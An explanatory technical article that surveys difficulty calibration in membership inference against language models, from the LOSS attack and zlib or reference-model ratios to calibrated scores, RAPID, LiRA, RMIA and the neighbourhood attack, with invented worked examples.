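# Difficulty calibration in loss-based membership inference against language models

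## Why a low loss does not show that a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of working out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The person attempting it has the record and can query the model, but cannot see the training set. For a language model, the record is a piece of text, such as a news article or a patient's notes. Researchers call any procedure for this task a membership inference attack, even when the person running it has every right to do so. The model being tested is the target model. A text in its training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member.

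Privacy auditors, copyright holders and people who test models all want to know whether a text was in the training data, but for different reasons. Privacy auditors ask because membership can itself be private. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a training set of cancer patients' health records, where showing that someone is in the set reveals their diagnosis. Copyright holders ask because they suspect that a developer took their work, and a plaintiff who cannot inspect the training set would like to get evidence from the model. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits asserting that generative AI infringes copyright. People who test models ask because a public benchmark measures memory instead of skill if its questions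 were in the training data. The field calls this contamination, and *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) treats it and membership inference as two sides of one problem.

An attacker who wants to extract training data can generate a large amount of text from a model and use a membership test to pick out the memorised passages. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) notes that for this purpose a missed member does little harm, while every false alarm makes the attack less useful. A false alarm is worse in court, because it wrongly accuses a developer of training on a text. *When language models remember too much*, a November 2026 news item from the German research centre RC Trust, reports the researcher Ivan Habernal's view that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training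 data, but not definitive proof.

### The loss, and who can read it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

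A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{L(x)}$. A loss of 3.4 is a perplexity of about 30, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises whenever loss rises, so any cut-off on loss is equivalent to a cut-off on perplexity.

The attacker needs the token probabilities to compute the loss, but not the model's weights. This is grey-box access, though much of the literature calls it "black-box". An attacker cannot compute the loss from a chat service that returns only finished text.

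How much training on a text lowers its loss also depends on the stage of training. Pre-training is the first run, over a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens, and developers commonly make a single pass over it. For that reason, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained their main set of models for one pass in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller dataset, often for several passes. Training on a text ten times in a small dataset lowers its loss much more than training on it once among billions of texts.

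### The LOSS attack

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training data, so members should tend to have lower losses than other texts. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack that needs one query to the model:

$$\text{call } x \text{ a member if } L(x) < \gamma$$

The LOSS attack uses the model's average training loss, which developers often published, as the threshold $\gamma$. In tests on image classifiers, with equal numbers of members and non-members, it always identified more than 99% of the members, but the number of non-members it mislabeled as members varied. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 87.4% of the examples it labeled as members were members. The figure was 69.4% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 50.5% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, about the same as random guessing.

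Much of a loss-based attack's success depends on overfitting. A model overfits when its loss on fresh data is much higher than on its training data. Yeom and colleagues studied a variant of the rule that answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. They proved that the share of members it labels "member", minus the share of non-members it labels "member", equals the gap between the two average losses divided by the largest possible loss. With no gap, this attack does no better than guessing. A language model after one pass over an enormous corpus looks more like the MNIST case, where the gap is small, than the CIFAR-100 one. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) give the combination of huge datasets and few passes as a main reason why attacks on pre-training data do poorly.

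The small gap is more of a problem because texts start from different losses. For example, a source file written after the target model's training ended cannot be a member, but the model predicts nearly every token of its licence notice because thousands of files with almost the same notice were in the training data. An odd paragraph that was in the training data once, such as one from a letter about repairing a harmonium, full of local names and half-finished sentences, can still have a high loss because training lowered it only a little from a very high starting point. The LOSS attack therefore wrongly classifies the licence notice as a member and the letter as a non-member.

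Texts outside the training data often share wording with it. Duan and colleagues measured how many seven-word sequences in held-out texts from the Pile, a public corpus on which several open models trained, also occur in its training portion. The average was 76.9% for GitHub code, and they attribute much of that to copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags. For Wikipedia it was 32.5%. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor who presents the result of an attack to a judge. The accused company answers by showing how often the same attack accuses it over texts that merely resemble its training data. The paper concludes that such attacks can identify a memorised group of similar records but cannot reliably identify which of them the developer used.

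Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and found that only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses were members, slightly worse than chance. These are the images on which the LOSS attack is most confident, so a low loss was no evidence of membership in this experiment. A high loss was good evidence of non-membership, since every image in the 1% with the highest losses was a non-member. That result may not carry over to pre-training, because this classifier had fitted its training images perfectly and a language model has not. In an experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), about 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. No threshold can be lower than that, so the attack could not label any example as a member without also mislabeling about a third of all non-members.

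### Four invented texts

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to difficulty, which varies from text to text independently of membership. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to correct for it. It uses the target model and a second model of similar size, trained on similar data that included none of the four texts.

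| Text | In the target's training data? | Loss under target | Loss under comparable model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice in a new file | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Routine weather bulletin | Yes | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Letter about a harmonium | Yes | 3.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Poem in dialect, unpublished | No | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.1 |

No threshold on the target model's loss separates members from non-members, because the licence notice, a non-member, has the lowest loss of the four texts. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the notice. A threshold of 2.0 also flags the weather bulletin, which is a member, but misses the letter, the other member. A threshold of 3.6 flags both members but still flags the notice. If we subtract the comparable model's loss from the target's, any threshold between −0.4 and 0 separates members from non-members. The comparable model also has a low loss on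 the notice and a high loss on the letter, so the difference is closer to the effect of training on each text.

The general rule is then

$$\text{call } x \text{ a member if } L(x) - d(x) < \gamma$$

where $d(x)$ is the text's difficulty, the loss one would expect on it from a comparable model that did not train on it. The LOSS attack is the special case in which $d(x)$ is the same for every text. Watson and colleagues gave the adjustment its formal definition and the name difficulty calibration. The cases in the literature differ mostly in where $d(x)$ comes from. It can be the size of the text after compression, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes as a partial correction and which attackers usually divide by instead of subtracting. It can be the loss of a second model, or the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text. The most expensive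 route is to train many models for the purpose, some with the text and some without, and compare the whole spread of their losses.

The rule has two limits even with a good $d(x)$. First, no outsider can observe the ideal value. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, imagine a developer who has collected the text, flips a coin to decide whether to drop it, and then trains the model. The ideal $d(x)$ is the loss from the run in which the text was dropped. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training set or could afford the rerun, so every $d(x)$ used in practice is a substitute. Second, training on a text lowers its loss by different amounts for different texts, and subtracting $d(x)$ corrects only for differences in their baseline loss. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 classifiers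 on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that an image's loss when left out and its loss when included vary separately. Some outliers are easy to fit, and some ordinary images are hard to fit.

### Counting the errors

At any threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the chance that the attack ranks a random member as more likely to be a member than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The four invented texts form four member/non-member pairs. The member has the lower raw loss in two of them, so the AUC is 0.5 for the raw loss, compared with 1 for the difference.

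AUC is convenient and widely reported, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones no one would use. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average success rate, but the first is a serious breach and the second is useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed low false positive rate (FPR). For example, the threshold can be set so that only 0.1% of non-members are misclassified as members, and the TPR is then the share of members correctly identified. Recent papers such as *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) report TPR at higher FPRs of 10% and 1%.

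The LOSS attack performs poorly at low false positive rates (FPRs). On CIFAR-10 its overall accuracy was about 60%, but below an FPR of 20% it did no better than chance. Carlini and colleagues also tested it on a small GPT-2 language model that they trained for 20 passes over half of WikiText-103, a Wikipedia corpus. Its overall accuracy was 50.0%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 0.1% of members, both no better than guessing. The calibrated attack of Watson and colleagues did much better, with 65.4% accuracy and 1.1% of members identified at the same FPR. It still missed almost 99% of members at that FPR, even though 20 training passes should have made them easy to detect.

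A low FPR matters so much because most texts that anyone might ask about are probably non-members. If $\pi$ is the share of members among the candidates, the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data, with a threshold that gives an FPR of 1%. The attack wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Even if it caught every member, 99 of the 199 flagged texts would be non-members. Real attacks catch far fewer members. Duan and colleagues measured a TPR of 2.6% at an FPR of 1% for the LOSS attack against a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with texts from the whole Pile. At that rate, the publisher would catch two or three members among roughly 102 flagged texts, so about 97% of the flags would be wrong. On a laboratory test set in which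 half the texts are members, 72% of the same attack's flags would be correct.

One response is to control the share of false accusations directly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) scores how well each candidate fits the distribution of non-members, adjusts those scores across all the candidates, and accuses only those that pass a preset level. This still requires knowing what the losses of non-members look like, which is hard for a commercial model. A common shortcut is to use texts from after the model's training data ended, since those are certainly non-members, but they also differ from older texts in topics, names and dates. Duan and colleagues set a threshold for the LOSS attack on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model so that it wrongly flagged 1% of newly created Wikipedia articles. The same threshold wrongly flagged 9.8% of held-out texts from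 the Pile. At that rate, the publisher's 9,900 non-members would yield about 970 false accusations instead of 99.

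## The first corrections, by compressor, smaller model and newly trained model

Researchers corrected for difficulty before the step had a name. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, wanted to recover passages from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Membership inference was the second step of the extraction, so the candidate texts were passages that GPT-2 itself had written. (Nicholas Carlini also led the work on CIFAR-10 classifiers and WikiText, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which appeared a year later.)

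### Ranking GPT-2's own output

The first attempt used the loss alone. Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and ranked them by perplexity, lowest first. Near the top they found memorised but uninteresting text, such as the full MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site, which appeared several hundred times. Most of the false positives were loops, where GPT-2 repeated a phrase such as "I love you" to the end of the passage. After a few repetitions, the next token is easy to predict from the preceding text, so the loss is very low whether or not the training data contained anything similar.

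To push the loops down the list, they divided GPT-2's log-perplexity, which is the loss $L(x)$, by a second measure of how predictable the passage is. One such measure was the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a standard compression library. Another was the loss of GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters and the same training data:

$$r_{\text{zlib}}(x)=\frac{L(x)}{B(x)},\qquad r_{\text{small}}(x)=\frac{L(x)}{L_{\text{small}}(x)}$$

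Here $B(x)$ is the number of bits in the compressed passage. A low ratio marks a passage as probably memorised, because GPT-2 predicts it much better than its compressed size would suggest.

zlib works within a single passage. When a string has already occurred, zlib stores a short pointer back to it instead of the string. A loop therefore shrinks to almost nothing, the denominator becomes tiny and the ratio goes up, while ordinary prose shrinks only to about half its size. GPT-2 Small demotes loops for another reason. It continues them about as confidently as the large model does, so the two losses are similar and the ratio stays near 1.

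In an invented example, two passages of 1,000 characters, a loop and a memorised forum post, have losses of 0.2 and 0.3. Ranking by loss alone puts the loop first. zlib compresses the loop to roughly 200 bits and the post to roughly 4,000, so dividing each loss by the compressed size gives 0.001 and 0.000075, and the post ranks well ahead. If GPT-2 Small has a loss of 0.25 on the loop and 2.4 on the post, dividing by those losses gives 0.8 and 0.125, which again puts the post first. The zlib ratio divides an average loss per token by the compressed size of the whole passage. This caused no problem in this experiment because every passage had 256 tokens, but with documents of different lengths it would favour the long ones unless the attacker also divided $B(x)$ by the length.

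Carlini and colleagues generated text in three ways and ranked each batch separately by six scores. For each of the 18 combinations, they took 100 passages from the top 1,000, favouring the highest-ranked, and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the passages against the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 passages were memorised.

| Ranking score | Text generated from nothing | Same, with more randomness in the first 20 tokens | Text continued from a few words of a web page |
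|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Loss divided by zlib size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Loss divided by GPT-2 Small's loss | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Loss divided by GPT-2 Medium's loss | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Perplexity divided by that of a lower-case copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

The 1,800 passages included 604 different memorised ones. Every correction beat plain perplexity on every batch, and zlib found the most in each. However, some of the success came from how the text was generated, since even plain perplexity found 39 memorised passages when GPT-2 continued real web pages.

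The zlib ranking had the highest count but not the most interesting finds. They were mostly news headlines, licence files and strings that recur on forums, and only one was a high-entropy string such as a random identifier, compared with 13 for GPT-2 Small and 10 for GPT-2 Medium. This is probably because a licence notice hardly repeats itself, so zlib cannot shrink it much, and a notice that occurs on thousands of pages looks as hard to predict as a private letter. A smaller language model has learned the notice too. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), which reuses both ratios on models that write source code, compares with a smaller model because both models have low perplexity on licence text, while only the larger one has low perplexity on rarer memorised code.

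GPT-2 Small is an odd choice of reference model because it trained on the same pages as the target. Carlini and colleagues would also have accepted a model trained on separate data, but they conjectured that a small model would do because it has less capacity to memorise rare text. Another of their experiments supports this, using a page in the training data that listed many web addresses, each a different number of times. The largest GPT-2 could reproduce every address that occurred 33 times or more, GPT-2 Medium about half of those, and GPT-2 Small none without extra help. If a reference model has itself memorised the text, its loss is too low to measure the text's difficulty, and the ratio moves back towards 1. That may be why GPT-2 Medium found fewer memorised passages than GPT-2 Small in all three batches, though the difference in the first batch is only 38 against 41.

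These counts measure how often the top-ranked candidates were memorised, but not the many memorised passages that the rankings missed. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports 165,628 distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens from the same model, so the 604 mainly reflects how many passages four people could check by hand. The candidates were also texts that GPT-2 had generated. An attacker who starts from a given document, as a publisher would, cannot assume that the model has ever generated it. GPT-2 was also a favourable target, since it made about 12 passes over its training data.

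### Subtracting the loss of a newly trained model

Watson and colleagues, who named the step, turned the comparison into a general formula and trained reference models for it on separate data. Write $s(h,x)$ for any score that is high when model $h$ seems to have trained on example $x$. The calibrated score is

$$s^{\text{cal}}(h,x)=s(h,x)-\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[s(g,x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the target model, and $g$ ranges over the models that the same kind of training would produce from other data from the same source. If the score is the negative loss, the formula gives $d(x)-L(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the average loss of the reference models. Watson and colleagues estimated that average from a single reference model in most of their experiments. They also applied the formula to other scores, such as the size of the gradient, and noted that Long and others had already subtracted a reference loss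 in 2018 to make a few very reliable accusations.

They justify the subtraction with an argument from a 2019 analysis by Sablayrolles and others. Suppose that training on a dataset $D$ produces model $h$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the total loss of $h$ on $D$. Suppose also that the attacker knows $D$ and only wants to know whether the training set was $D$ or $D$ plus the example $x$. The best test compares how probable $h$ is in the two cases, and the logarithm of that ratio works out as

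$$\log\frac{p(h\mid D\cup\{x\})}{p(h\mid D)}=-\ell(h,x)-\log\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[e^{-\ell(g,x)}\big]$$

where $g$ ranges over models trained on $D$ alone. The last term appears because the probabilities must sum to 1 in both cases. If the loss on $x$ is about the same in every run, that term is close to the average of $\ell(g,x)$, and the whole expression becomes the calibrated score. So subtracting a reference loss approximates the best possible attack, given the two assumptions. Probabilities of this form follow for stochastic gradient descent only under certain conditions. The greater difficulty is that outsiders do not know $D$ for a commercial language model, and Watson and colleagues themselves trained their reference models on different data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes their average over OUT models as a cheaper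 stand-in for the exact correction for each example.

In the experiments, each target model trained on half of a private dataset, and the other half supplied the non-members. The reference model trained on separate public data with the same settings. The table gives the AUC of the loss attack on some of the datasets. The last column is for a variant that takes less compute.

| Dataset | Loss alone | Minus loss of one new reference model | Minus loss of target after further training |
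|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (bank customers) | 0.542 | 0.648 | 0.594 |
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| CIFAR-10, with altered training images | 0.603 | 0.690 | 0.674 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-100, with altered training images | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.551 |

The gain is largest where the target has overfitted somewhat but the raw loss still does not separate members from non-members well. On CIFAR-100 the raw loss already separates them well, because the classifier was right on 94% of its training images and only 37% of new ones. Calibrating with a single reference model therefore mostly adds noise. With ten reference models the calibrated AUC was 0.914, slightly above the uncalibrated attack, so the small fall with one model seems to come from a rough estimate of difficulty. ImageNet, with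 over a million images, is the dataset in the table most like a language model's training set, and the gain there was 0.01.

Calibration also lowered the attack's best accuracy in some cases, from 71.2% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.1% to 82.9% on CIFAR-100. Watson and colleagues analysed why, using a simplified attack based only on whether the models classify an image correctly. The uncalibrated version flags an image as a member if the target model classifies it correctly. The calibrated version also requires the reference model to get it wrong. But two separately trained models disagree on some images by chance. On 8% to 12% of non-members, the target was right and the reference wrong, so the calibrated version flags them by mistake. The opposite chance disagreement, which helps the attack on members, occurred on at most 2% of members. Accuracy fell by three to six percentage points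 as a result. However, a flagged image is more likely to be a member, and the simplified attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

The last column of the table shows what Watson and colleagues call calibration via forgetting. The attacker continues training the target model on other data from the same source, instead of training a reference model from scratch. Neural networks forget some of what they have learned when they are trained on new data, and earlier work had found that they forget atypical examples first. The model's loss on a member of the original training set should therefore rise towards what it would have been without that example, while its loss on a non-member should change little. The attacker subtracts this later loss from the original one. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.676 for the raw loss and 0.731 for calibration with a newly trained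 reference model. The model probably still remembers something of the members after the extra training, which would make their estimated difficulty too low.

Forgetting saves computing, but the attacker needs the target's weights, which is more than grey-box access. The method suits a developer auditing its own model, or anyone studying a model with public weights. The attacker also needs data that is similar to the training data but new to the model, which is hard to find when a language model has already trained on most of the public web.

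### Masked language models and the missing likelihood

The loss formula for language models assumes that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Masked language models such as BERT are instead trained to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of each passage, from the words on both sides. They give a probability for any hidden token but none for a whole passage, so it is unclear what an attacker should compare between the target and the reference model. Earlier attacks on these models had used only the target's loss, and several papers had concluded that masked models leak little about their training data.

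Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, got round the missing likelihood by treating the model as an energy-based one. An energy is a number that is low for likely passages and high for unlikely ones. They hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the negative log-probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens, and averaged the result over ten random choices of which tokens to hide. Writing $E(s;\theta)$ for the energy of passage $s$ under a model with weights $\theta$, they defined its probability as

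$$p(s;\theta)=\frac{e^{-E(s;\theta)}}{Z_\theta}$$

The normalising constant $Z_\theta$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over every possible passage, and nobody can compute it. The comparison with a reference model with weights $\theta_R$ does not need it:

$$\log\frac{p(s;\theta_R)}{p(s;\theta)}=E(s;\theta)-E(s;\theta_R)+\big(\log Z_\theta-\log Z_{\theta_R}\big)$$

The part in brackets depends on the two models but not on the passage. It adds the same amount to every passage's score, so it does not change their order. The attacker sets the threshold by looking at the scores of known non-members, for example at the value that lets through 10% of them, and the constant moves that threshold by the same amount as the scores. What remains is the target's loss on hidden tokens minus the reference model's, which is the calibrated score of Watson and colleagues in a new setting. (The test uses one reference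 model and is not LiRA, although the paper calls it a likelihood ratio attack.)

Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked existing versions of ClinicalBERT, which had trained on the hospital records of more than 46,000 patients in the MIMIC-III research collection. As the reference, they used a public BERT model trained on biomedical text from PubMed, which covers similar subjects but contains no MIMIC-III notes. The members were 4,072 passages from the training records, and the non-members were 4,072 passages from 89 patients whose records ClinicalBERT had never trained on.

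The AUC rose from 0.662 with the target's loss alone to 0.900 with the difference. The share of members caught rose from 15.6% to 79.2% at an FPR of 10%, and from 1.1% to 60.4% at an FPR of 1%. These results reverse the conclusion of the earlier papers, since the models had leaked all along and the uncalibrated attack was too weak to detect it. With ordinary BERT, which was trained on general text, as the reference, the AUC was 0.883 and the attack caught 71.5% of members at an FPR of 10%. The attack therefore still works fairly well with a poorly matched reference model, at least when the target has trained intensively on a small specialised collection.

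The choice of non-members can make an uncalibrated attack look more effective than it is. In one comparison in the paper, taking the non-members from a different set of medical notes, i2b2, raised the AUC of the loss alone from 0.662 to 0.812, although the target and the members were the same. Much of that increase must come from telling the two collections apart. The calibrated attack's AUC changed little, from 0.900 to 0.881.

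Another experiment used a version of ClinicalBERT whose training passages each began with the patient's name. Names are hard to predict, so they raised the members' average loss from 1.61 to 2.14. The LOSS attack's AUC fell to 0.561 because many members' losses were now too high for the attack to identify them as members. The calibrated attack's AUC rose to 0.960 because the names were much harder for the reference model to predict than for the target. The harmonium letter in the earlier example illustrates the same effect. Some of the calibrated attack's improvement may reflect the format rather than memory of particular patients, because the non-members had no names in front of them and the target may have learned to expect a name at the start of a passage.

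This attack has returned with diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked tokens. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, on 1,000 documents from each of six kinds of text. Their reference is each model before fine-tuning, which is nearly ideal because it differs from the target only by the training in question. The attack masks the tokens on which the reference model is least confident, since training has the largest effect there, and averages the difference in log-probability between the two models. It limits how much any single token can contribute, so that a few extreme tokens do not cause false alarms. The mean AUC was 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream. The loss alone never exceeded 0.60 on any kind of text, and the loss divided by the zlib size never exceeded 0.63. Without the reference model, the attack reached only 0.609 on LLaDA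 and 0.638 on Dream, so most of its strength comes from the reference.

### Non-members that calibration gets wrong

Subtracting a reference loss can also make membership scores less accurate. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and split the images by the target's loss into small (below 0.002), medium (up to 1) and large. Among the images with small losses, calibration moved members to the top of the ranking, as intended. The images with large losses were nearly all non-members, which the raw loss had sorted correctly. Calibration raised the membership scores of about half of these non-members, some to above 7. A score of 7 means the reference model's loss on the image was 7 higher than the target's, so both models did badly on the image and the reference happened to do much worse.

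He and colleagues give two reasons. The reference model trains on a limited sample of the data, so it can make an image look harder or easier than it is. And the loss on a given image varies from one training run to the next. If it varies with variance $\sigma_{\text{tar}}^2$ for the target and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2$ for the reference, and the two runs are independent, then the difference between them varies with variance

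$$\sigma_{\text{tar}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2$$

The difference should average zero for non-members, but with this much spread some of them will score far above zero. The attacker must raise the threshold above those few to keep the false positive rate low.

Under the Bayes argument for calibration, replacing the exact term with a plain average is safe only when the loss on $x$ is stable between runs. Suppose two reference models have losses of 1 and 9 on some image and the target has a loss of 3. The average is 5, so the calibrated score is +2 and the image looks like a member. The exact term, $-\log$ of the average of $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-9}$, is about 1.7, so the score should be −1.3, which suggests a non-member.

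RAPID, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, uses the raw score again alongside the calibrated score. The attacker first trains a shadow model, which stands in for the target and is trained on data the attacker knows, and a few reference models, four in the main experiments. A small neural network then learns from the raw and calibrated scores of the attacker's own examples to tell the shadow model's members from its non-members. It can learn, for instance, that a high calibrated score does not indicate membership when the raw loss is also high. To test an example, the attacker gives the network both of its scores.

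On CIFAR-10, RAPID caught 5.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.4% for plain calibration and 0.0% for the loss alone. RAPID's AUC was 0.776, while plain calibration's was 0.629, below the 0.643 of the loss alone. On CIFAR-100, plain calibration fell much further below the loss alone, with an AUC of 0.750 against 0.866. Watson and colleagues, however, found that calibration raised AUC on CIFAR-10. Differences in the networks and training recipes probably explain the conflict. In these tests, plain calibration improved the few most confident accusations but made the overall ranking worse.

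The evidence on text is thinner. He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes to classify pairs of sentences, then attacked the classifier. With the smaller BERT, RAPID identified 1.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.4% for plain calibration. With the larger one, both methods identified 0.2%. The attacks used the classifier's loss on the label, not its loss on the words, so the result is weak evidence about texts in a language model's pre-training data.

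Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, reached a similar attack by a partly different route. They also found the raw score useful beside the calibrated one and trained a classifier on both. But the non-members that gave them the most trouble had low losses under the target and high losses under the reference model, so the raw score could not expose them. They suggest that the target learned to predict these non-members from very similar examples in its training data. They therefore also gave the classifier information about how many similar examples each record has. The same error occurs with text when a non-member quotes at length from an article that was in the target's training data but not in the reference model's. Training more reference models on the same data would not remove it, because the low loss is an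 effect of the target's training data.

Errors that come from chance are easier to correct. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) tests a rebuilt version of RAPID on 12 dataset and model combinations, all using images or tables, with 64 reference models that had not trained on the example. Adding the raw loss to a plain calibrated score raised the share of members caught at a 1% FPR from 12.8% to 20.7%. Adding it to a score that also accounts for how much each example's loss varies between runs raised the share only from 24.6% to 24.7%. Brännvall suggests that RAPID's gain at low FPRs is largely a correction for that variation. A loss difference of 3 is strong evidence if the reference models' losses on the example all lie within 0.2 of each other, but weak evidence if they range from 1 to 9. The plain calibrated score already used the exponential average from the Bayes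 argument, so that average does not solve the problem alone.

### What has taken their place

Attacks that use the variation between runs have replaced the plain difference wherever researchers can train many reference models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) lists two main reference-model attacks, LiRA and RMIA. LiRA fits one distribution to the losses of IN models and another to the losses of OUT models. RMIA compares the example with many others from the same population and needs far fewer models, between one and four according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*.

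RMIA is closer to the older method than its description suggests. At its standard setting, when some reference models trained on the example and others did not, it ranks examples in the same order as the target's loss minus an exponential average of the reference models' losses. Lassila and others proved this, and Brännvall draws on their proof and shows that LiRA belongs to the same family but has more quantities to estimate for each example. With 8 reference models, the simpler methods in the family detected more training examples at low FPRs than the more elaborate ones, but with 254 they detected fewer. The order reversed somewhere between 32 and 64 models.

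The newer attacks are also weaker under realistic conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested LiRA on models trained with measures against overfitting. The attacker had to set the threshold with its own models, and members made up at most 10% of the candidates. LiRA was less effective than earlier evaluations had suggested, and its positive predictions were less reliable.

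## The neighbourhood attack, which compares a text with altered copies of itself

Most of the corrections so far measure a text's difficulty with a second model, which works best if it has trained on data much like the target's. Attackers seldom have such data, least of all for private collections such as medical records. For that reason Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, kept the target model and changed the text instead. Carlini and colleagues had already tried one altered copy, when they compared GPT-2's perplexity on a passage with its perplexity on the same passage in lower case. Mattern and colleagues make $K$ copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_K$, each with one word changed, and use the target's average loss on them as the difficulty:

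$$\text{call } x \text{ a member if } L(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\tilde x_k)<\gamma$$

The altered copies are called neighbours. The method assumes that the target model was not trained on them, and that people were about as likely to write them as the original text.

### How BERT proposes the neighbours

A paraphrasing program would change a sentence's structure as well as its words, and the structure affects the loss. Mattern and colleagues therefore replace single words, using BERT to find the replacements. Simply hiding a word and having BERT fill the gap can change the meaning, because the prediction then doesn't depend on the original word. Given "The movie was" and a gap, BERT may well produce "bad" where the original had "great".

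The attack uses a technique from a 2019 method for finding synonyms by Zhou and others. The word to be replaced stays in the sentence, but BERT receives a damaged version of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. Dropout sets each of those numbers to zero with a probability of 70%. Enough of the meaning survives to steer BERT towards similar words.

BERT still gives much of its probability to the original word $w$, and how much varies from one position to the next. To make candidates at different positions comparable, the attack divides the probability of each replacement $\tilde w$ by what is left after removing the original:

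$$\text{swap score}(\tilde w)=\frac{p(\tilde w)}{1-p(w)}$$

In an invented example, the text is "The ferry was late again because of fog". BERT gives "late" a probability of 0.60 and "delayed" 0.20, so "delayed" scores 0.20/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50. It gives "fog" 0.10 and "mist" 0.18, so "mist" scores 0.18/(1 − 0.10) = 0.20. The two replacements have almost equal probabilities, but "delayed" scores much higher. The attack ranks the candidates from all positions together and keeps the best 100, each of which gives one neighbour, so it needs 101 loss calculations for each text instead of one.

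The next table uses only four neighbours, again with invented losses, under two models that differ only in whether they trained on the sentence.

| Text | Loss under a model that trained on the sentence | Loss under a model that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry was late again because of fog | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| The ferry was **delayed** again because of fog | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| The **boat** was late again because of fog | 3.4 | 3.5 |
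| The ferry was late again because of **mist** | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| The ferry was late again because of **snow** | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mean of the four neighbours | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Sentence minus neighbours | −0.5 | −0.1 |

A threshold of −0.3 classifies the sentence correctly for both models. The difference is not quite zero under the second model because the neighbours read a little less naturally than the original. The neighbours' mean is slightly lower under the first model than under the second because training on a sentence also helps a model predict near-copies of it.

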